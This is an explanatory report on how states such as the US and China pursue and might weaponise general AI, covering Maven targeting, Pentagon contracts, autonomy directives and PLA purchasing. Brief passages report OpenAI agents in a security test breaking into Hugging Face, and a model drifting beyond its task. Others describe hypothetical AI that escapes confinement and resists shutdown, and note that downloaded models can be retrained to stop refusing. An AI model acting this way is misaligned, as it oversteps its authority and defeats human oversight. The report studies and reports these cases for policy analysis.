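# How Great Powers Pursue and Might Weaponise General AI

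## What does it mean for a state to weaponise general AI?

General AI is artificial intelligence that can do many kinds of intellectual work, unlike software made for one job. The term covers the language models that companies already sell, as well as the more advanced artificial general intelligence, which may or may not exist yet, and superintelligence. The United States, China, Russia and North Korea all want such systems for their armed forces and intelligence services, though they start from very unequal positions. A state weaponises general AI when it uses the technology to harm an opponent or to make a threat of harm believable, even if the AI is not attached to a weapon.

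### General models and narrow ones

A general-purpose model is an AI model, usually built on language, that people can use for many kinds of task without rebuilding it for each one. The same model can draft a contract, write software, translate an intercepted message and outline a supply plan. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field.

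These are working definitions, and writers on the subject draw the lines differently. Jim Mitre, who heads the work on emerging risks at RAND, an American policy research organisation, told US senators in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that AGI has "human-level or superhuman-level intelligence", a description that includes superintelligence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio distinguishes the two. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, he argues that AI that could do AI research as well as the best human researchers would multiply the research workforce. Some experts think the step from AGI to superintelligence might then take between a few months and a few years.

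*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the US Congress's yearly defence act, orders the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and to assess whether rivals are pursuing it. The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027. The section does not define AGI. Since September 2026, US officials have also used "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, so the phrase in an official statement may refer only to today's models.

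Most of the AI that armies have fielded so far is narrow. For example, engineers train a target recogniser on labelled pictures of armoured vehicles so that it can label new pictures. It cannot work out why the vehicles are there or what to do about them, but its narrow task lets a buyer test it on a fixed set of images and learn roughly how often it errs. A general-purpose model cannot be tested as thoroughly, because nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

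In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) class image recognition and the last phase of targeting as narrow AI, and systems that plan, reason and coordinate as general AI. They expect general systems to change the balance of power more, though OpenAI sells such systems and so has an interest in that forecast. They also note that the line between the two is blurring as general systems take over specialised functions. The distinction is still useful for reading the news, because a report that an army uses AI to find targets is not by itself evidence that it uses general AI.

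### Five routes from a model to force

The least dramatic way to weaponise general AI is to use it for advice. A decision-support system is software that sorts information or proposes options for a commander, who formally decides. If it uses a general-purpose model, it can draw on almost any document or report and propose almost any course of action. Pruet and colleagues explain how this might yield a sudden advantage. They define a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions over which a system can reliably judge the consequences, given limited time, computing power and information. Some operations contain traps, which are moves that look attractive until several steps later. If a trap becomes apparent only at the sixth step, a side that can see five steps ahead will fall into it, while a side that can see seven can set it. The value of an extra step of foresight can therefore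 jump from nothing to a great deal. The argument is theoretical, and they cite no real headquarters where this has happened.

Asking a model for advice can become a form of espionage. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography, the basis of much modern encryption, and kept it secret for years before it appeared in the open literature. Pruet and colleagues use the case to show that a sufficiently clever outsider can rediscover a technical secret without stealing anything. A capable enough model might rediscover the secrets of a rival's weapons programme in the same way.

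A second route is to attack computer networks. In testing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. An attacker can use such a flaw if they find it before the program's owner repairs it. Encryption may also be at risk. In early December 2026, the US government and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers could not break, after what three US agencies called recent cryptographic advances. The newsletter writer Zvi reported the statements in *AI #197* but held off on a full account until the facts were clearer.

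General AI could also direct autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A small specialised program may well continue to steer each drone in the last seconds before it strikes. A general model would be better suited to coordinating many machines, dividing tasks among them and changing the plan when some fail. This is similar to a staff officer's work, except that no officer would need to approve each attack.

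A state might also use general AI to design weapons or to find ways of defeating existing ones. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times faster, so that by 2040 the field has advanced by a century. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first deployed, the science of detection would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. Second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, depends on submarines staying hidden. Researchers are using AI to look for materials for better detectors, but no breakthrough has been confirmed. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues concede that very few measurements exist of how much AI speeds up science. They also quote two sceptics,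 Kapoor and Narayanan, who think it might slow science down by letting researchers make good predictions from bad theories and so keep the theories for longer.

A state can coerce a rival without any of these things happening, as long as the rival believes they could. Bengio argues that whoever controls the first superintelligence may gain enough power to stop everyone else from building one. Short of that, AI is hard to use as a threat. A state can parade a missile and still have it afterwards, but if it shows a rival a hole in the rival's network, the rival will close it. A government therefore has reasons both to hint at its capabilities and to keep quiet about them, and its opponents have to guess what it can do.

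Whichever route it takes, a state must also be able to absorb what it acquires. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a military without that ability is like someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

### Four things that "release" can mean

When a company announces the release of a model, it usually means that customers can send requests to a copy that stays on the company's own servers. In arguments about security, "release" has four other senses, which differ in who decides and whether anyone can reverse the decision. Much depends on the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes a model work, because whoever holds the file can run the model and alter it.

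| Sense of "release" | Who decides | Who can run the model afterwards | Can anyone reverse it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing the weights | The developer | Anyone with enough computing power | No |
| Losing the weights to theft | The thief | The owner, the thief and whoever gets a copy from the thief | Hardly ever, and the owner may not notice |
| Deploying a system in operations | The state that uses it | The same people as before | Yes, by switching it off, though the damage remains |
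| A system acting outside its authority | Nobody | The owner, unless the system has copied itself elsewhere | Only if someone notices in time |

A model's safeguards include its training, filters, contract terms and access rules, and most of them stop working once the developer publishes the model's weights. The developer can no longer filter requests or refuse a customer, and anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The danger is limited for now because the best models have not been published. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, gave the leading closed model 58 points on its index and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46, although Kimi's weights were not yet online.

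Theft would close such a gap at once. Lawfare reported that Congress gave the National Security Agency's AI Security Center the job of writing guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.

The public version of a model can be a poor guide to what a state might deploy. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as its public Claude Fable 5.2, but it has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available only to organisations Anthropic has vetted.

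AI models can take unauthorised actions that are mild or serious. As a mild example, Zvi complained in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but misjudges what the user wanted and drifts beyond its task. In a serious case, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents on a security test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps by itself.) OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company's researchers' shift towards safety work sped up after the incident. No state had ordered the attack, but if the target had been a state, it might not have known that.

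### RAND's five problems

Mitre opened his testimony by asking what the US government would do if a company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. He then set out five problems that AGI would pose for national security.

"Wonder weapons" are capabilities that appear suddenly and give their owner a large first-mover advantage. One example is a cyber attack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back through its own networks. Whether general AI could produce an advantage that large is disputed.

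"Systemic shifts" are slower changes in what makes a state strong. For example, AGI might make hidden forces easier to find, and a navy that depends on hiding would then lose value even if its fleet were intact. Mitre adds that, in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it. If that holds for AGI, the country with the best laboratory may not gain the most.

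The problem of "empowered nonexperts" is that general AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction, or comparable tools, that they could not have made before. A model could act as a "malicious mentor" to someone who wanted to write destructive malware. Mitre cautions that knowing how to build a weapon is not the same as building it, though agents may narrow that gap by doing some of the work.

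He uses "artificial entities" to mean AI that acts independently enough to count as an actor in world politics. He imagines a system with strong programming skills that escapes confinement, spreads through computer networks and resists being turned off.

"Instability" comes from the race itself. A government that believes its rival is about to gain a first-mover advantage may act on that belief even if it is wrong. Mitre compares this to the miscalculations people feared in the Cold War.

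All five problems are scenarios, and Mitre gave no probabilities for them. Specialists disagree about which deserves the most worry. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagree over whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or would mainly spread the means of destruction more widely. According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of his research, Mitre stressed that progress on one problem can make another worse. Bengio gives the example of a country that races to build AGI before its adversaries and so raises the risk of losing control of it. He also warns that the people who control such a system could turn it on their own country's institutions, a danger missing from RAND's list.

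### Capability in late 2026

The strongest current models do some extremely hard work well and some ordinary work badly. METR's assessment of 20 November found that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Progress is clearest where a computer can check the answer. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. Yet when METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models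 tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met its standard for an employee. OpenAI estimates that by October its agents could finish 46 percent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks alone, up from 23 percent in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam treats workplace figures like these as evidence that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities. He may be right about their current abilities, but that doesn't settle how fast they are improving. METR's study of Anthropic, parts of which the company redacted, estimated that recent progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

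Whether any of this amounts to AGI has been openly disputed since OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) supports Marcus's point about definitions, since neither executive named a definition or a test. Test scores also depend on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 62.7 percent with standard software and 99.9 percent with software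 that preserved its reasoning between steps. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). If AGI means doing most cognitive work as well as capable people do, Hong's result and METR's are evidence that it has not arrived. For a defence ministry, the more practical question is which tasks a given model does reliably enough to stake lives on.

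### Why companies hold the strongest models

No ministry built any of these models, which Mitre, in a video that RAND published with his testimony, named as one of the difficulties for Washington. The main reason is money. Private investment in AI in the United States passed $100 billion in 2024, and the largest computing companies spent several times that on infrastructure in 2025. The Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing in 2025 was about $140 billion. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. Companies can spend this much because they expect to sell the same model to banks, hospitals and programmers, whereas an army would have to justify the cost from its own needs. Companies also hold back their best models for a time. Zvi's newsletter quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford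 as saying that the laboratories have unreleased models more powerful than anything on sale. A government that wants the most advanced models must therefore buy access to them, compel a company to hand them over, copy them or steal them.

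## How is the United States putting frontier models to military use?

The United States has so far chosen to buy access to frontier models. Since July 2025 the Pentagon has signed agreements with most of the American companies that build them. It runs the models in an office assistant open to about three million staff and, separately, in classified systems that help officers plan operations and choose targets. Official announcements describe the office work in some detail, but public information about what language models contribute to targeting comes mostly from company documents and anonymous sources.

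### From Project Maven to the frontier laboratories

The military's main targeting software grew out of a $120,000 demonstration. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan were filming far more than analysts could watch, and some of the footage was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, wanted software to sift the video, and a colleague paid a start-up the $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. According to Lawfare, this persuaded the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, who approved Project Maven in April 2017.

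Google, an early partner in Maven, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a company that combines data from many sources, stepped in and now supplies the Maven Smart System, the platform on which soldiers use Maven's output. In 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million to expand the platform from hundreds of users to thousands (Breaking Defense, *New contract expands Maven AI's users 'from hundreds to thousands' worldwide*, 2024). The platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. CSIS estimates that it has about 80,000 today, by extrapolating from Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months.

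In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered that Maven become a programme of record, an approved acquisition with its own budget line. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) notes that every combatant command already used it. Combatant commands are the joint headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. The Pentagon has asked for $2.3 billion in 2027 for Maven and a companion system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, wants Maven to cover supply, readiness and budgets as well, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

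For its first seven years, Maven relied on narrow AI, mainly image recognition. It began using general-purpose models after November 2024, when Palantir and Anthropic announced that they would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. No other frontier company had a model on those networks at the time.

### What the 2025 contracts bought

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now SpaceXAI), each worth up to $200 million. The official announcements were vague about what the money would buy. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) gives much more detail, based on more than 400 heavily redacted pages that the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept has a possible conflict of interest because it is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

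The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including "warfighting", automated decisions, logistics and intelligence. They also agreed to a standing exchange of information, which made them advisers to the Pentagon as well as suppliers. The Pentagon could give them test data based on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its own plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and take part in tabletop exercises. Google would also report on how adversaries use AI.

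Later versions of the contracts added items whose descriptions the government has withheld. An OpenAI amendment of 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks, allows the company's engineers to work inside military units, including combatant commands. It has a section headed "System Oversight", but the text under the heading is entirely blacked out. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it has from Google and xAI, but it is still waiting for their classified-network agreements, which may contain one.

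Two other documents show the Pentagon asking OpenAI to make its model refuse fewer military requests. Both parties said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such clause. OpenAI says the signed agreement bars using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. But TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* reports that OpenAI and Google both allow "any lawful government purpose". The two accounts are hard to reconcile without the full text of the agreement.

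Contracts are good evidence of what a buyer wanted, but finding out what it then did requires looking at the systems themselves.

### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

GenAI.mil is a portal on the Pentagon's unclassified network where soldiers, civilians and contractors can use commercial models. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Staff, some of whom had not heard of the portal, saw a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI". On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*, 2026). Users may enter sensitive but unclassified information. Data entered into the ChatGPT version stays inside the Pentagon's environment, and OpenAI may not train on it.

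The portal passed one million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and had 1.7 million by the end of August. In September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than that total. But most users in the first six months had evidently only tried the portal or used it occasionally. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, counted 1.6 million people who had used it at all in that period, and "tens of millions" of prompts. Even 99 million prompts would average about 60 per person, or between two and three a week. Yet Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2026).

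The US military uses frontier models mostly for paperwork in personnel, supply and contracting. The best results come from small teams that build a tool for one job. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Captain Ryan Hetrick says an agent that the team he leads built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, but he gives no error rate.

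Unclassified work can still reveal secrets. At the same event, Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software, described a hypothetical model that can read maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans, all properly protected. If someone asks which units will struggle in the next 60 days, the model may produce an assessment of weaknesses that appears in none of the documents. The Pentagon's new software rules address a simpler danger. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any change it makes to functions critical for safety or security.

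The classified deployments run on separate networks under separate agreements. DW reported that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced such agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that builds open models. Anthropic was not included because of its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. A Pentagon official told reporters that only some of the seven had active contracts and that others would get theirs later, according to the Miami Herald. The Commercial Dispatch, citing one unnamed person familiar with the deal, reported that one company's terms call for human oversight of missions in which the AI acts fully or partly autonomously.

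Michael has said the Pentagon will never again depend on one supplier. But replacing a model on a classified network takes much more work than switching one on in a commercial cloud. CSIS could not establish which of the new suppliers' models, if any, would run inside Maven.

### From a sensor to a strike

CSIS used the Pentagon's public demonstrations, Palantir's documents and interviews in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* to reconstruct how Maven handles a target. The steps are listed below in order.

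| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | Drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals flow into one map. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had 179 data sources in 2024. | Sensors and ordinary data software |
| Detection | A yellow box appears around a possible target. | Image recognition, a narrow AI |
| Validation | An analyst confirms or corrects the label. | A person |
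| Interpretation | The analyst asks questions in plain language about patterns across thousands of detections, the enemy's intent or possible courses of action. | **A language model** |
| Matching | The screen shows which aircraft or other weapons could strike, compared by time, distance and fuel. | A recommendation algorithm |
| Approval | A user picks an option and orders the strike. | A person |
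| Assessment | Live images show the effect. | Sensors and a person |

An analyst can consult the language model at several points in this sequence, so its position here is approximate. A strike can also go ahead without it. The evidence for what the model does is weaker than for the other steps. It comes from a former Maven technology chief, who described the model's uses to Manson, and from Palantir's 2023 demonstration, which showed an invented scenario with features the company was still planning.

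An officer gives the order, but the model may already have shaped what the officer sees. If it has summarised a thousand detections and proposed three courses of action, the officer can reject all three but cannot easily notice a fourth that it left out or a detection that it misread. The value of the final approval depends on whether the officer has the time and means to check the original images.

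Maven saves time. Cukor recalls that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again. Nobody has published measurements that separate the two effects. CSIS adds that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it offers no error rates to support this, and staffing and time figures from an exercise cannot show it.

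### Venezuela and Iran

It is well established that US forces used Maven in the war with Iran, which began in February 2026. CSIS reports that the system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before, but does not explain how it arrived at the comparison. That is about one target every 86 seconds, but staff may have prepared and approved many of the targets long before the war, so we cannot infer from that rate how long anyone looked at each. Stanley has since said that the war exposed a gap in planning: commanders needed to compare their operations with a 90-day picture of their munitions stocks.

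The role of a general-purpose model is less certain. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported in March that Central Command had used Claude in the bombardment, including for "target identification", even though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had by then moved to ban it. Indirect evidence supports the report. Claude was the only frontier model in Maven at the time, so if officers used Maven's language features in those weeks, they were almost certainly using Claude. But "target identification" could mean anything from proposing a building as a target to summarising a report about one.

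Once a model runs on a classified network, its supplier may know little about how people use it. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know.

The evidence in the Venezuelan case is even weaker. US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 (CSIS gives the month as February), and according to press reports citing unnamed sources, they used Claude through a Palantir system. The specific system and the model's role remain unknown. Claude might have translated documents or helped plan the raid. Neither case is evidence that a language model chose a target or released a weapon by itself.

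### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to speed the adoption of drones and robots across all the services. It is also meant to combine buying the machines with using them, so that operators and engineers can adapt them quickly. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target date of 1 October 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt, under Owen West, director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is to prepare for the command.

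The president can create a combatant command himself and need only notify Congress within 60 days, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate must still confirm its four-star commander. Hegseth also wants the command to have its own budget and buying powers, as Special Operations Command does, and that may require a new law. Otherwise, the services would keep most of the money, and the command would have to persuade them to spend it on what it needs.

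Some in Congress proposed a similar command first. Novelly's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026) reported the proposal in June, and the Senate Armed Services Committee put it in its version of the 2027 defence act. The House is less keen, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts from the chairman of its Armed Services Committee. West's team issued its first deadlines exactly two months after the speech, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The team plans to work on the legislation with Congress during December and have a commander ready for nomination by early January.

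On 1 October the Army's acting secretary ordered the service to set up its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, and told units to speed up work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance for fielding by the 2028 budget year. These plans all concern machines and how to buy them, and do not specify whether a general-purpose model or narrow programs will coordinate the machines.

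### What directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, permits autonomous weapons on certain conditions, though people often mistake it for a ban. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a person need not approve each attack. A weapon must work as intended, stay within a set area, allow someone to stop it and resist enemy tampering. Senior officials must review it before development and again before deployment unless it is exempt, according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon technology programme. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense judged that the rewrite added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits.

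The directive leaves out two of the most important uses of general AI. It does not apply to cyber operations, and it does not treat Maven as an autonomous weapon, because a person orders the strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes counting the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, its reviewers would have to examine the language model in that chain as well as the missile.

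On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to DefenseScoop (2026), it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. The directive may have been revised out of public view, but no new version appears to have been published, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn that a hasty revision could shorten testing or reduce the room for human judgement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, described the update as a chance to tighten definitions, since "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning.

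In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, finds that the Pentagon has sharply cut its testing of major weapons and its work on civilian harm, so these problems are unlikely to be fixed without further action.

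### Planning for AGI itself

Official planning for AGI is much less advanced than the use of existing models described so far. The best-known planning document is the 2024 annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The commission's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The comparison is loose, because the original project was a secret effort under Army control, whereas the commission wanted long-term government contracts for private AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority in the defence supply chain for what they need.

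A year later, in the 2026 defence act, Congress settled for the planning committee. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The committee is to work out how the Pentagon should evaluate, adopt and govern systems more advanced than any in existence, but its plan will not give the Pentagon a laboratory or a model.

The administration's 2027 budget request comes closer to the commission's scale, with $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Owning computing capacity would make the government less dependent on the companies' data centres, though it would still need their models. The request does not commit anyone to building AGI, and the money may never arrive, because it was part of a separate spending bill that Defense Daily reported appeared to have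 reached a dead end by December.

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts have the four companies predict the risks of their next models so that the military can "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest, and that the companies' forecasts tend to serve their own interests by dwelling on an arms race and speculative catastrophes. Her concern is reasonable, but the companies know more about their unreleased models than outsiders do, so the remedy would be to check their forecasts independently rather than do without them.

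Project Meridian, a second study that Hegseth announced in September, has a similar problem because two of its three leaders, Musk and Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril, run businesses that sell to the Pentagon. The study is meant to identify the capabilities that the US military will need in future wars. Its report is due on 28 January 2027, according to MeriTalk, three days before the AGI committee's.

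## What is China's military doing with general AI?

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want general-purpose models for office work, medical records, software, command systems and practice in cyber attack. They mostly ask for commercial Chinese models that anyone can download. The public evidence is weaker than for the United States and consists mainly of purchase notices, which show what military units hoped to buy, along with official speeches and the PLA's newspaper.

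### Intelligentised warfare

Chinese leaders divide the PLA's modernisation into three stages. Mechanisation supplies modern machinery such as ships, tanks and aircraft. Informatisation connects it through networks and data. Intelligentisation adds AI and other new technologies, and Chinese planners call the kind of fighting they expect to follow "intelligentised warfare".

China's military doctrine starts from the belief that information decides modern wars. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), links this belief to two further ideas. "System destruction warfare" means paralysing an opponent by striking the points that hold its forces together, such as communication networks, sensors and command posts. "Multi-domain precision warfare" means using AI to find those weak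 points and hit them. A general-purpose model that could read reports, translate intercepts and compare them with satellite images would suit this work. Many narrow programs would suit it too, and Chinese officials call both kinds of AI "intelligent", so the word alone does not show which kind they mean.

Xi Jinping, who leads both the Communist Party and the armed forces, repeated the aim on 30 July 2026 at a study session of the Politburo, the party's senior leadership body. According to the state news agency Xinhua's English report, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), he called for more "military application of unmanned intelligent technologies" and for the gradual creation of "an intelligent military system". He also told the PLA to meet its goals for its centenary in 2027 and to test new capabilities rigorously under combat-like conditions.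 "Unmanned" technologies probably means drones and other machines without crews, though the Indian news agency PTI took it to mean AI tools in general. Xinhua's report mentions neither language models nor AGI. It shows that military AI is a priority for China's leadership, but the evidence about particular models comes from much lower levels.

### The House committees' report

On 20 November 2026, the US House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published a joint report that cites Chinese military purchasing records. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an account of the report by the news agency IANS, describes five of these records.

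| Date | Models named | What the military wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | GLM, from the Beijing company Zhipu | Models on a military office network, where staff could adapt them for local use |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development work with both models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax | Help with writing software and building AI agents, entirely on an internal network without internet access |
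| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems, with support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |

Most of this resembles the work American staff do on GenAI.mil. The January and 10 July notices are closer to combat, though one concerns servers for development and the other a training ground. The May document was only a request for comments, which a buyer uses early on to ask companies what is feasible. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek.

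They also had a policy to argue for. The inquiry was about American companies that build Chinese models into their products, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), so the PLA was a side issue. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* reported that when the inquiry began, John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, already said that two of those companies' choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day". Seven months later the report made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and federal contract work, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

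The committees chose which notices to cite, so these few examples cannot show what the PLA usually buys. A notice that names DeepSeek for attack training is very useful to their argument, but that is no reason to think they invented any of the notices. They also cited the hospital notice, which does little to support it.

The report seems weaker on what Chinese models might do to the American companies that use them. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, likes one of the report's proposals very much but finds the report "a bit handwavy" about specific risks. The report warns that ordinary security checks might miss problems in Chinese models, but Uren replies that this is probably true of any AI system.

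### Larger samples

In a much larger study of Chinese military purchasing, Probasco and colleagues at CSET collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (invitations for companies to bid) that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected these from a larger set using keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a model, and then read a large share themselves, checking the translations against the original Chinese.

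Some of the requests clearly involve general-purpose models. One was for "large foundation models" that would work together on video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. Another was for a language model to gather information from the internet about people the PLA might try to influence, and to analyse individual targets closely. A third was for a language model to watch online data for early signs of an epidemic. Other buyers asked for rapid translation of Ukrainian documents, forecasts of unrest and political tension, and a system to make fake video and audio from a library of material in at least ten languages.

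Many more of the requests the study describes are for narrow AI, such as software to recognise submarines by their sound, track ships or judge bomb damage from drone images. One system was to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues see a particular effort to counter American strengths, especially submarines and satellites. They did not count the requests by technique because many documents are too vague or combine several techniques, so the share of the 9,000 that concerns general-purpose models is unknown. Their sample ends in December 2024, before four of the five notices in the table.

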